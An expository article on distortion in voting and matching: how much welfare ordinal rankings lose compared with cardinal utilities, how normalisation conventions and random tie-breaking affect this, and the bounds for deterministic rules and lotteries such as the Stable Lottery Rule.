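# What rankings lose compared with numerical values in voting and matching, and how random tie-breaking affects welfare

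## Rankings, utilities and the measure of what is lost

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Matching theory studies how to assign people to things such as flats, jobs or school places. In both fields, most procedures work from rankings. Voters put candidates in order, families list schools, and a fixed rule turns the lists into an outcome. A ranking records that someone prefers one option to another, but not by how much, so a rule that uses only rankings will sometimes favour a mild preference over a strong one. Since 2006 researchers, many of them computer scientists, have tried to measure how large the resulting loss can be. Ties are a related problem, because people are often indifferent between options and schools often give many applicants the same priority. Someone has to turn these ties into strict orders, usually by lottery,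 and the design of the lottery affects who gets what.

### Voting, assignment and their vocabulary

In the voting problem, n voters elect one of m alternatives, and the winner is the outcome for all of them. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) uses "election" for most situations in which people settle on one option together, which would include choosing a meeting time. In the assignment problem, n people each receive a different one of n items, and each person cares only about their own item.

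Behind every ranking the theory supposes a utility function, which gives each option a number of at least zero, higher for options the person likes better. The list of everyone's numbers is the utility profile, and the list of everyone's rankings is the preference profile. A ranking is consistent with a utility function if it never places an option above one that the person values more. Two options of equal value may therefore appear in either order. The social welfare of an outcome is the sum of everyone's utilities for it. (Economists have long disputed whether one person's utility can be added to another's at all.)

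A mechanism is a rule that turns what people submit into an outcome. An ordinal mechanism uses only the rankings they submit, while a cardinal mechanism may also use numerical values. Eraslan, Fox and colleagues, in *Cardinal-Preference Mechanism Welfare Gains*, describe how a cardinal mechanism for schools could use a website on which each student gives every school a numeric score. Either kind of mechanism may use a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes, and social welfare is then an expected value. The simplest voting lottery is random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and elects that voter's first choice.

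People may misreport their preferences. A mechanism is truthful if nobody can gain by doing so, whatever the others submit. For mechanisms with a random element, *Truthful Mechanisms for Matching and Clustering in an Ordinal World* (2016) gives a strong version of this condition, under which the mechanism must be a lottery over deterministic mechanisms that are each truthful. Random dictatorship meets it because, once the draw has picked a voter, she gets her favourite by naming it and no other ballot counts. Plurality, which elects the alternative with the most first places, is ordinal but not truthful, because a supporter of a hopeless third candidate can gain by ranking first whichever of the two front-runners she prefers.

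Utilities also need a scale, which a person's choices do not determine. As Eraslan and colleagues note, multiplying all of someone's scores by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change that person's preferences over lotteries. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention. Unit-sum utilities add up to 1 for each person, while unit-range utilities run from 0 for each person's worst option to 1 for their best. Unit-sum is more common in work on voting, and Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, in *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, explain its appeal as giving everyone an equal pool of points to distribute. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, adds that with unbounded utilities there is little hope of proving any reasonable guarantee. Results do not always carry over from one convention to the other. For example, *Social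 Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms* (2015) leaves open whether its general lower bound on the welfare lost to strategic reporting also holds under unit-range.

Another approach replaces utilities with metric costs. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) describes both frameworks. In the metric framework, voters and alternatives are points in an unknown space, such as a map of political opinion. A voter's cost for an alternative is the distance between them, and voters rank nearer alternatives higher. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. Two voters who are both very close to a must therefore be at nearly the same distance from b. The unit-sum convention puts no such constraint across voters.

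### One pair of rankings, many possible welfares

Take two voters and two alternatives. Voter 1 ranks a above b, and voter 2 ranks b above a. Under unit-sum utilities voter 1's value for a can lie anywhere between 1/2 and 1, and so can voter 2's value for b. Infinitely many utility profiles thus produce this one preference profile, among them these:

| Voter 1's values for (a, b) | Voter 2's values for (a, b) | Welfare of a | Welfare of b |
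|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

An ordinal mechanism receives the same input in every row, so it must give the same answer each time. If it elects b, that is the best choice for the values in the bottom row, and for those in the middle row a and b give equal welfare. In the top row, voter 1 values only a and voter 2 values both equally, so electing b gives welfare 0.5 when a would give 1.5, a ratio of 3. This is the largest possible ratio. If x is voter 1's value for a and y is voter 2's value for b, the welfare of a is 1 + x − y and the welfare of b is 1 − x + y, and x − y cannot exceed 1/2. If the mechanism elects a instead, the bad case occurs in the bottom row.

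A fair coin does better. The welfares of a and b always add up to 2, so the coin gives an expected welfare of exactly 1 whatever the true values are. The best alternative never offers more than 1.5, so the ratio never exceeds 1.5. Biasing the coin in either direction raises the worst-case ratio. If a wins with probability 0.6, for example, expected welfare under the bottom row falls to 0.9 and the ratio rises to about 1.67. The fair coin improves only expected welfare. It still picks the wrong alternative half the time, and welfare can then be as little as a third of what it could have been.

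Distortion generalises this calculation. Fix a mechanism and a preference profile. For every utility profile consistent with those rankings, divide the highest social welfare that any outcome achieves by the social welfare that the mechanism achieves, and keep the largest ratio. Then repeat this for every preference profile and again keep the largest. In symbols, with sw for social welfare, u for a utility profile and σ for the rankings it induces, the distortion of a mechanism f is

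distortion(f) = max over u and σ of [ max over x of sw(x, u) ] ÷ sw(f(σ), u).

A mechanism with a distortion of 1 always achieves the maximum possible welfare. With a distortion of 3, it achieves a third of that maximum in the worst case. For metric costs, distortion is instead the mechanism's cost divided by the lowest possible cost.

*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) computes exact distortions for elections with any number of voters. With two alternatives it finds the same figures, 3 for the best deterministic scoring rule (a rule that awards points by position in each ranking) and 1.5 for the best randomised rule. It also proves that a search for the worst case need only consider dichotomous utilities, under which a person values some options equally and the rest at zero. Every unit-sum utility function consistent with a ranking is a weighted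 average of such functions. The test of whether the best alternative has more than d times the welfare of the chosen lottery is linear in each voter's values, so a weighted average cannot pass it by a wider margin than the best of the functions being averaged. With two alternatives, only (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) remain to be checked, and these are the values in the top and bottom rows of the table.

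Random dictatorship is equivalent to a fair coin when two voters disagree. It does slightly worse in larger electorates, where Ebadian and colleagues calculate a figure of 1.522. In the worst case, about 41 per cent of the voters care only about a, while the others rank b first but barely care which wins. The losses grow with the number of alternatives, and they grow fast for deterministic rules.

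The same arithmetic applies to assignment, but here the loss arises when people's rankings agree. Suppose two people both rank item x above item y, with values (1, 0) for the first person and (1/2, 1/2) for the second. Giving x to the first person produces welfare of 1.5, and giving it to the second produces 0.5. Because the rankings are identical, an ordinal mechanism has no basis for choosing between these assignments, so it again risks a ratio of 3, or 1.5 if it tosses a coin for x.

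These numbers depend on how utilities are scaled. Under unit-range utilities with two alternatives, every voter values their favourite at 1 and the other at 0, so the ranking determines every voter's utilities and majority rule has a distortion of 1. With no normalisation, voter 1 might value a at 1,000,000 while voter 2 values b at 1. A deterministic mechanism's ratio then has no upper limit, and the coin flip's ratio approaches 2.

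Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced the concept of distortion and its name. Their voters were autonomous software agents, which, unlike people, usually attach an exact utility to each candidate, so the voting procedure discarded numbers that already existed. Much of the later work has human voters in mind, and Anshelevich and colleagues allow that people may not know their own values. The definition is the same in both settings, even though human voters might be unable to supply the missing numbers if asked.

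### Why designers still ask for rankings

The obvious remedy is to collect numerical values, and the usual argument against doing so is the effort it takes. Boutilier and colleagues point to behavioural economists who hold that people find utilities hard to construct, and add that most people find it considerably easier to compare and order options.

Ordering ten or twenty projects is probably easier than scoring them, but the evidence is mixed and the margin looks modest. In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) recruited just over 1,800 people online to vote on which public projects a hypothetical city should fund, each using one of six ballot formats. Those who divided 100 points among the projects took longer to vote than those who ranked projects by value. They were also the least likely to pass a check of whether they remembered simple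 facts about their vote, while people using rankings were the most likely to pass. Yet those who divided points rated their format as quite easy to use. The slowest format was a ranking by value for money, and *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) summarises the same experiment as showing similar voting times for every other format.

Rankings also need no common scale. If one parent scores schools out of 10 and another scores them out of 1,000, their rankings can still be compared, but a mechanism that added up raw scores would in effect let the second parent decide. Aziz gives the extreme case for dividing items when one person may receive several, where whoever reports the highest utility for every item receives all of them.

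Normalising the reports stops that crude inflation, but voters can still exaggerate. Suppose a cardinal mechanism asks the two voters for unit-sum values for a and b, elects the alternative with the higher total, and tosses a coin if the totals are equal. Voter 1 reports (1, 0). Voter 2 values a at 0.45 and b at 0.55. If she reports this honestly, a wins. If she reports (0, 1), the totals are equal and she gets a coin toss, which she prefers. The two reports then contain no more information than the rankings. Nuñez and Laslier (2010), in *Overstating*, found this pattern in equilibrium, where no voter can gain by changing only their own ballot. In large elections with several candidates, strategic voters who can express intensity overstate it, and voting rules that offer different sets of grades have the same equilibria. The result does not hold with few voters, who need not exaggerate. *Preference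 intensity representation*, a later journal article, gives a more exact condition for rules that add up ballots. Two such rules are strategically equivalent in large elections if they share the same extreme ballots, up to rescaling. Intermediate grades make no difference there because strategic voters do not need them.

### Three kinds of tie

"Tie-breaking" can refer to ties in a person's preferences, in a school's priorities or between winning alternatives, and the consequences for welfare differ.

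A voter may be indifferent between options. Voter 2 in the top row of the table values a and b equally, but the ballot requires an order and she happens to write b first. Boutilier and colleagues allow for this by letting one utility function correspond to several rankings, and in part of their analysis they assume that people break their own ties uniformly at random. If the ballot had allowed weak rankings, which may contain ties, voter 2 could have reported her indifference, and the mechanism could have elected a without making her worse off. Allowing ties would not remove the whole problem, though. If she values a at 0.499 and b at 0.501, her strict ranking is honest, and electing b still gives a ratio of just under 3.

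School districts typically set priorities by broad criteria, such as having a sibling at the school or living nearby, so many applicants are tied. When there are more tied applicants than seats left, a lottery puts them in order. These priorities are not utilities and do not count toward social welfare. The lottery affects welfare because students may want the same seat with very different intensity.

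Alternatives can also tie for the win under the voting rule itself, as a and b do when each has one first place. Anshelevich and colleagues define plurality with such ties broken arbitrarily, while Boutilier and colleagues, in their analysis of approval-style scoring rules, choose uniformly at random among the top scorers. In the two-voter election, going from arbitrary to uniform random tie-breaking is enough to reduce the distortion from 3 to 1.5. Exact ties are rare in large electorates, but a near-tie can cause almost as much distortion. If 51 voters out of 100 rank a first but are nearly indifferent between a and b, and the other 49 care only about b, plurality elects a outright, although b would have produced about 2.9 times the welfare.

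## When adding up utilities makes sense

A voter's ranking of a above b above c doesn't show whether she thinks b is almost as good as a or hardly better than c. It also doesn't show how strong her preferences are compared with other people's. Two voters may both place b exactly halfway between a and c, even though one has ten times as much at stake. Social welfare is the sum of people's utilities, so calculating it requires both kinds of information.

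Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, separates comparisons of gains from comparisons of levels. Deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert requires comparing gains, while deciding which friend is better off to begin with requires comparing levels. Finding the alternative with the highest total utility requires only that gains be comparable. Adding 10 to all of one person's utilities raises every alternative's total by 10, so their order stays the same, but multiplying that person's utilities by 10 can change which alternative is best.

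Distortion is a ratio of welfares, so it requires a meaningful zero as well as a common unit. For example, if two outcomes have welfares of 1.5 and 0.5, the ratio is 3. Adding 1 to one person's utility for every outcome changes the welfares to 2.5 and 1.5, which lowers the ratio to about 1.67.

### Measuring one person's intensity

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numerical utilities from choices between lotteries. We can set a voter's utility at 1 for her favourite option, a, and 0 for her least favourite, c. We then offer her a choice between b for certain and a lottery that yields a with probability p and c otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.9, her utility for b is 0.9.

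*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains why these numbers also predict her choices between more complicated lotteries. She regards each possible outcome as equivalent to some chance of a, with c otherwise. Substituting those chances turns any lottery into a single overall chance of a, which equals the lottery's expected utility. She prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This works only if her preferences satisfy certain axioms. For example, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others must never reverse her preference between them.

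The numbers also give a definite meaning to how strongly a person prefers one option to another. If she prefers a to b and b to c, Harsanyi's algebra implies that the difference in utility between a and b is larger than the difference between b and c exactly when she prefers a coin toss between a and c to having b for certain.

The endpoints 1 and 0 were arbitrary, however. With 30 for a and 10 for c, her utility for b would be 28. These numbers describe the same preferences, as any such rescaling does, because b still lies nine tenths of the way from c to a. Another voter's choices might also place b at nine tenths, but this wouldn't show which of them cares more.

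### Why intensities alone do not escape Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 shows that no rule for turning people's rankings of three or more alternatives into one social ranking can meet four conditions. The rule must work for every combination of individual rankings, and it must rank x above y whenever everyone does. The social ranking of x and y must depend only on how individuals rank x and y, a condition called independence. Finally, there must be no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.

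Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that replacing rankings with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities does not avoid the impossibility if the rule cannot compare utilities between people, even though these utilities contain more information. Comparing only utility levels between people is enough to avoid it, as Sen (1999) explains in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*.

Independence lets the rule use only people's utilities for x and y when it ranks those two. Suppose Ann's utilities for them are 1 and 0.9 in one profile, and 1 and 0 in another. She seems to care much more in the second. But multiplying the first pair by 10 and subtracting 9 turns it into the second, and without comparisons between people a rule must ignore such changes of scale. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives the general formula for turning any two unequal numbers into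 any other two in the same order. The rule can therefore use only Ann's ranking of x and y, so Arrow's theorem applies again. Measuring intensity requires utilities for at least three alternatives, for example to locate b between a and c, and independence allows only two at a time.

Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to give up independence. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) discusses relative utilitarianism, which adds up unit-range utilities. This rule meets Arrow's other conditions and needs no prior assumption that utilities are comparable, but it violates independence because a voter's best and worst alternatives affect how much her preference between x and y counts. Baccelli argues that the rule still makes comparisons between people. It compares each person's gain as a share of that person's full range, and these shares are the same on every scale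 that fits the person's choices.

### From comparable gains to a sum

If gains can be compared between people, adding utilities is close to unavoidable. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The rule must satisfy independence, and it must favour any change that helps someone and hurts nobody. Its rankings must not depend on which person has which utility, and they must stay the same when anyone's zero point changes, provided that everyone keeps the same unit.

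Suppose two people have utilities (1, 5) under one alternative and (4, 2) under another, so both sum to 6. Since names do not matter, (4, 2) is as good as (2, 4). Since zero points do not matter either, we can compare (1, 5) with (2, 4) after subtracting 1 from the first person's utilities and 4 from the second's, which gives (0, 1) and (1, 0). These differ only in who gets the 1, so the alternatives are equally good. Repeating these steps shows that any two alternatives with equal sums tie, and the condition about helping someone then implies that a larger sum is better.

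When people's utility levels can be compared but their gains cannot, d'Aspremont and Gevers use two further conditions to derive leximin rather than a sum of utilities. Leximin ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is, then by the next worst-off if there is a tie.

Harsanyi derived a sum in another way in 1955. His aggregation theorem assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries and society's evaluation of lotteries all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It also assumes a Pareto condition: lotteries that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall, and a lottery that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone is better overall. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the main step with fruit. Ann would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit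 they want or both get coconuts. In another, it decides which of them gets the fruit they want while the other gets a coconut. Each person has an even chance of getting the fruit they want in both lotteries, so by the Pareto condition the lotteries are equally good overall. If coconuts for both count as zero, the value of satisfying Ann and Bob together must equal the value of satisfying Ann alone plus the value of satisfying Bob alone.

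The theorem establishes a weighted sum but does not determine the weights. How much Ann's apple counts against Bob's strawberry is a separate moral judgement, and unit-sum and unit-range are two ways of making it. Sen also doubted that the theorem supports utilitarianism; Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report his verdict that it is "primarily a representation theorem". The utilities being added describe preferences over lotteries and need not be proportional to well-being. For example, if utility is the square root of well-being, giving two people 5 units of well-being each produces more total utility than giving one of them 10 and the other nothing, although total well-being is the same.

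### The premises behind distortion

Distortion is a good way to judge voting and assignment rules if four disputed premises hold: people have utilities, the sum of those utilities is the right goal, the worst case matters, and the utilities share a scale.

Anshelevich and colleagues say that few people dispute that numerical utilities exist. There is more controversy about what they mean. Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities merely express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. For example, a voter may choose b over a lottery because she dislikes risk, even if she finds b mediocre. When the rule is itself a lottery, her attitude to risk is clearly relevant to how good the rule is for her. This defence of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities is weaker for deterministic rules, but there are ways to measure the intensity of preferences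 without gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe one in which people compare exchanges, judging for example whether swapping c for b is a bigger improvement than swapping b for a.

The most familiar objection to adding up utilities is that the sum ignores how they are distributed. Sen gives the example of someone who gets less enjoyment from income than others do because of a disability. Maximising the sum would give this person less income, when many people would think they should get more. Sen also points out that people living in lasting deprivation may come to want little and take pleasure in small things. Their utilities would then understate how badly off they are, and asking for numbers instead of rankings would not correct this.

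The usual response to the distributional complaint is to change the goal. Aziz notes that researchers also study the smallest utility in the group and the product of everyone's utilities, and the definition of distortion extends to both. But finding the smallest utility requires comparing utility levels across people. The product, which Baccelli discusses, ranks outcomes in the same order whatever unit each person uses, but it requires positive utilities and a meaningful zero. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even when both levels and gains are comparable, the feasible rules must be insensitive to a range of distributional issues.

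*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) proves that under unit-range the worst case always occurs when every voter values each alternative at either 1 or 0, and dichotomous utilities play the same role under unit-sum. Few electorates have such extreme preferences, so worst cases can look contrived. The argument for studying them is that a designer who sees only rankings may have no reliable data on how utilities are distributed, and a worst-case guarantee needs none. A low distortion is therefore more informative than a high one, because it limits the loss for every utility profile the model allows, while a high distortion shows that a bad profile exists but not how often anything like it occurs.

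A shared scale is the hardest premise to defend. In 1938 the economist Lionel Robbins wrote that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", and most economists came to agree that comparing utilities between people had no scientific basis. Sen replies that some comparisons are easy. Nero's gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of the other Romans, and we can accept this without matching everyone's utilities exactly. Harsanyi adds that errors in such comparisons do not make them meaningless. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive as a unit. These arguments make rough comparisons credible, but none implies that each person's utilities add up to 1 or that everyone's range has the same length.

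### The dispute over normalisation

The choice between unit-sum and unit-range can decide which alternative counts as best. Suppose two voters care only about a, while three prefer b, think c is 60 per cent as good and get nothing from a:

| | Unit-range values for (a, b, c) | Unit-sum values for (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 2 voters | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Each of 3 voters | (0, 1, 0.6) | (0, 0.625, 0.375) |
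| Social welfare | (2, 3, 1.8) | (2, 1.875, 1.125) |

Alternative b is best under unit-range, and a is best under unit-sum, although the voters' preferences, even over lotteries, are the same in both columns. Unit-sum divides the three voters' values by 1.6 because they also like c, so they have less influence on the choice between a and b. If c withdrew, b would have a welfare of 3 and a would have 2 under both conventions. Under unit-sum, the presence of c therefore changes the best choice from b to a, even though nobody ranks c first.

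Unit-range can also reverse a ranking, but in a different way. Suppose a new alternative d is worthless to the first two voters and so bad for the other three that, on their new scales, a rises from 0 to 0.8 while b stays at 1. The welfare of a is now 4.4, while b's is still 3. Both reversals violate Arrow's independence condition.

Unit-sum also requires a meaningful zero, which von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities lack. With two alternatives, values of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2) describe the same preferences over lotteries. Both satisfy unit-sum, but the first voter gains 1 from getting the preferred alternative and the second gains only 0.6. Unit-range removes this difference by rescaling both voters' values to (1, 0).

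Aziz asks why anyone should normalise when people's real utilities follow no such convention. One answer is that giving each person equal weight can be part of the goal. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) observes that using unit-sum utilities is equivalent to allowing any non-negative utilities and normalising them in the definition of welfare. This requires no claim about how strong people's preferences really are, but the chosen form of equality still has to be defended. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) cites three axiomatic arguments for adding utilities on a 0-to-1 scale. It also cites a rival proposal for judging consumption, under which a little extra consumption at the poverty line counts equally for everyone. The axioms clarify what each convention commits its users to, but they have not settled which convention is right.

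### What distances assume instead

Metric costs are comparable across voters if a unit of distance is equally bad for everyone. The costs don't need to have the same total or range for each voter. For example, a voter whose views are far from every candidate's can have high costs whoever wins.

*Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions* (Kizilkaya, Aggarwal and Micha, 2026) gives an example in which a voting rule has no information about how voters' costs compare. Voter 1 and candidate a are at position 0 on a line, and voter 2 and candidate b are at position 1. Each unit of distance costs voter 1 one unit and voter 2 x units, but x is not an input to the rule. If the rule elects a, the total cost is x, while electing b would have given a total cost of 1, so the ratio between them is x and has no upper limit. A rule that elects b has the same problem with the voters' roles reversed.

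When costs are distances measured in a shared unit, the triangle inequality limits how much voters' stakes can differ. No voter can gain more than the distance between a and b from replacing one with the other. A voter who is indifferent between them has a cost of at least half that distance whichever wins. These constraints make much smaller bounds possible for metric costs than for unit-sum utilities.

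## Electing one alternative when utilities are normalised

With two alternatives and unit-sum utilities, distortion is 3 for the best deterministic rule and 1.5 for the best lottery. As the number of alternatives, m, grows, the lowest achievable distortion grows as m² for deterministic rules and as √m for lotteries, up to constant factors. With 100 alternatives, it is about 5,000 for deterministic rules and at most 20 for lotteries.

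### Why deterministic rules lose a factor of m²

Plurality gives the upper bound. With n voters and m alternatives, at least n/m voters rank the plurality winner first. Each of these voters has a value of at least 1/m for the winner, because a voter's favourite has the largest of m values that add up to 1. The winner's welfare is therefore at least n/m². No alternative can have a welfare above n, so the ratio of the highest welfare to the winner's is at most m².

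For the lower bound, suppose the voters form m − 1 equal groups, each with a different favourite, and everyone ranks b second. A deterministic rule must elect either b or one of the favourites.

- If it elects b, every voter may value only her favourite. The welfare of b is then zero and the ratio has no upper limit.
- If it elects the first group's favourite, that group may value all m alternatives equally, at 1/m each, while every other voter values her top two at 1/2 each. The winner gets 1/m from each voter in the first group and nothing from anyone else. Alternative b gets the same from the first group, plus 1/2 from every voter in the other m − 2 groups. The ratio is 1 + m(m − 2)/2, which is 41 with ten alternatives.

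Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*, give an exact formula for any profile. If a rule elects w, its distortion on that profile is

1 + m × (largest total support for a rival) ÷ (number of voters who rank w first).

A rival's support is the sum of 1/k over the voters who prefer it to w, where k is the rival's position in each voter's ranking. The formula follows from the worst values each voter could have. A voter who ranks w first must value it at 1/m or more. A voter who prefers the rival to w can value w at zero, but she can value the rival at no more than 1/k, since she values the k − 1 alternatives above it at least as much. All other voters can value both at zero.

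The formula gives plurality a distortion of exactly 1 + m²/2. A rival has at most as many first places as the winner, and every other voter who prefers the rival contributes at most 1/2, so the rival's support is at most n/2. The winner has at least n/m first places, and dividing gives the result. With 100 alternatives, plurality's distortion is 5,001, and the shared-second-choice example shows that no deterministic rule can get below 4,901. When there are many alternatives, other deterministic rules can improve only slightly on plurality's worst case.

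The formula also implies that electing an alternative nobody ranks first has unbounded distortion. The Borda count can elect such an alternative. It gives an alternative m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on down to zero. With four or more alternatives, it elects b in the example. Anshelevich and colleagues credit Procaccia and Rosenschein with the original proof that Borda's distortion is unbounded.

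Alternative b looks like a sensible compromise, so it is odd to count its election against Borda. Distortion divides the best alternative's welfare by that of the elected one, so it is infinite when b is worthless to everyone. But in that case the best alternative is worth something to only a ninth of the voters, so there is little welfare to lose. Caragiannis and colleagues also study regret, the largest possible difference between the two welfares per voter. With ten alternatives, electing b can reduce welfare by at most 1/9 per voter, whereas electing one of the favourites can reduce it by 4/9.

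### What a lottery can achieve

Choosing each alternative with probability 1/m, regardless of the ballots, has far lower distortion than any deterministic rule when m is large. Each voter's values sum to 1, so her expected utility is 1/m. Expected welfare is therefore n/m, and the distortion is at most m.

Random dictatorship uses the ballots but can do almost as badly. In the example with the shared second choice, suppose every voter values her top two alternatives equally. Then b has welfare n/2 and each favourite has welfare n/(2(m − 1)). Random dictatorship never elects b, so the ratio is m − 1.

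Boutilier and colleagues proved that no lottery can get below order √m. Suppose the voters form √m equal groups, each with a different favourite (and that √m is a whole number). The probabilities of these favourites add up to at most 1, so at least one of them, say a, has a probability of 1/√m or less. Now let a's supporters value only a, and let everyone else value all alternatives equally. The welfare of a is more than n/√m. The lottery's expected welfare has two parts:

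- The n/√m supporters of a get 1 if a wins, which contributes at most n/√m × 1/√m = n/m.
- Each of the other voters gets 1/m whoever wins, which contributes less than n/m.

The total is below 2n/m, so the ratio is above √m/2. With 100 alternatives it is about 5.7.

The same authors came close to matching this bound with what is now called the harmonic rule. It gives an alternative 1/k points each time a voter ranks it in position k. With probability 1/2 the rule draws an alternative uniformly at random, and otherwise it draws one with probability proportional to its points. As in the formula above, a voter cannot value her kth choice at more than 1/k, so an alternative's points are at least its welfare.

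The points awarded add up to n·H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m is roughly the natural logarithm of m. If the best alternative has at least n√(H/m) points, the second half of the lottery gives it at least a 1/(2√(mH)) chance of being elected, which secures that fraction of its welfare. If it has fewer, its welfare is also below n√(H/m), and the uniform half contributes n/(2m) to expected welfare. In both cases the distortion is at most 2√(mH), which is about 46 with 100 alternatives.

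Boutilier and colleagues also designed a more complicated rule whose distortion is of order √m multiplied by the iterated logarithm of m. The iterated logarithm is the number of times one must take logarithms to reach 1 or less, and it is at most 5 for any realistic election. The remaining gap from order √m therefore had no practical importance, but the rule was artificial and nobody knew whether distortion of order √m was achievable.

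### Stable lotteries

Ebadian, Kahng, Peters and Shah settled the question in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*. Their rule elects a single alternative, but it starts from a committee, which is a set of k alternatives. A rule risks a large loss if it gives little probability to the alternatives that a large group ranks highly, because that group may care a great deal while everyone else is nearly indifferent. A committee that represents most voters guards against this.

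For a committee X and an alternative a, let V(a, X) be the number of voters who prefer a to every member of X. The committee is stable if V(a, X) is less than n/k for every alternative a outside X, so that no group large enough to deserve one of the k seats unanimously prefers the same outsider to every member of X. In the example with √m groups, the committee of the √m favourites is stable because it includes every voter's first choice.

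Some preference profiles have no stable committee. A stable lottery relaxes the condition by requiring only that, for a lottery over committees X of size k, the expected value of V(a, X) is below n/k for every alternative a. Cheng and colleagues proved in 2020 that a stable lottery always exists.

The proof treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses a lottery over committees and the other chooses an alternative a to make V(a, X) as large as possible. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same if the second player has to commit first, to a lottery over alternatives. The first player can then draw k alternatives independently from that lottery and fill any seats left empty by repeats with arbitrary alternatives. Since a is drawn from the same lottery, it is one of k + 1 independent draws, and by symmetry the chance that a given voter strictly prefers it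 to all the others is at most 1/(k + 1). Summing over voters, the expected value of V(a, X) is at most n/(k + 1), which is less than n/k.

For m alternatives, the Stable Lottery Rule draws a committee of size √m from a stable lottery with probability 1/2 and elects one of its members at random. Otherwise, it elects an alternative drawn uniformly from all m. Its distortion is at most 2√m.

For any committee X, let its total be the sum of every voter's utilities for all its members. Given any alternative a, a voter who ranks some member of X above a gets at least as much utility from that member as from a. The V(a, X) voters who prefer a to every member of X may get nothing from the committee, but each values a at no more than 1. The committee's total is therefore at least the welfare of a minus V(a, X). In expectation over the stable lottery, the total is at least the welfare of a minus n/√m.

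Let W₁ be the expected welfare of the committee half of the rule and W₂ that of the uniform half. Each committee member wins with probability 1/√m, so the expected total is √m·W₁. The uniform half has W₂ = n/m, so the term n/√m equals √m·W₂. Substituting both gives

√m·W₁ ≥ (welfare of a) − √m·W₂.

Rearranging shows that W₁ + W₂ is at least 1/√m times the welfare of a. The rule's expected welfare is half of W₁ + W₂, so it is at least 1/(2√m) times the welfare of a. This proves the bound, since a can be the best alternative. The lower bound is √m/2, so the rule's guarantee is within a factor of 4 of the best possible.

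The rule is more a proof device than a serious proposal for elections. Half the time it ignores the ballots and picks an alternative uniformly at random, so even one that every voter ranks last can win. Ebadian, Kahng, Peters and Shah point out that shifting probability from one alternative to another that everyone prefers does not increase the distortion, but this helps only where voters are unanimous. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* notes that this rule and the harmonic rule have unbounded distortion under metric costs. This happens because the uniform choice may elect an alternative that is arbitrarily far from everyone.

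Lotteries also do not suit every group. Caragiannis and colleagues, some of whom worked on the group-decision website RoboVote, think randomised rules are most practical when the group will draw from the lottery many times, or when the voters are software agents for which the outcome of a single draw does not matter. For RoboVote they preferred deterministic rules.

### How much of this depends on unit-sum utilities

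The deterministic bound of m² combines two factors of m. One arises because the winner may have only n/m first places, and the other because a voter who likes everything equally values her favourite at only 1/m. Unit-range utilities remove the second factor, since every voter values her favourite at 1. The plurality winner then has a welfare of at least n/m, so the distortion is at most m. The shared-second-choice profile again gives a nearly matching lower bound of m − 2, when the winner's supporters value only the winner and all other voters value their top two at 1.

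For lotteries, switching to unit-range utilities does not change the order of the worst-case welfare ratio. The proof for the Stable Lottery Rule uses only two facts about utilities: no value exceeds 1, and each voter's values add up to at least 1. Unit-range utilities have both properties, so the bound of 2√m still applies. A lower bound of the same order needs a new profile, because voters can no longer be indifferent between all alternatives. In this profile, all n voters have different favourites, and they form √n groups of √n voters, each with its own shared second choice. Any lottery gives at least one of these second choices a probability of at most 1/√n. If that group values its second choice as highly as their favourites, and all other voters value only their favourites, this second choice has a welfare of √n and every other alternative has at most 1. The lottery's expected welfare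 is then below 2. Since m = n + √n, the ratio is again of order √m.

Without normalisation, rankings are close to useless in the worst case. Boutilier and colleagues consider a profile in which each alternative is ranked first by at least one voter. Any rule must elect some alternative with probability at most 1/m, and a voter who ranks that alternative first may value it so highly that all other utilities are negligible. The ratio then approaches m or more, while a uniform draw, which ignores the rankings, guarantees a ratio of at most m.

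| Utilities | Best deterministic rule | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-sum | order m² | order √m |
| Unit-range | order m | order √m |
| Not normalised | no upper limit | m |

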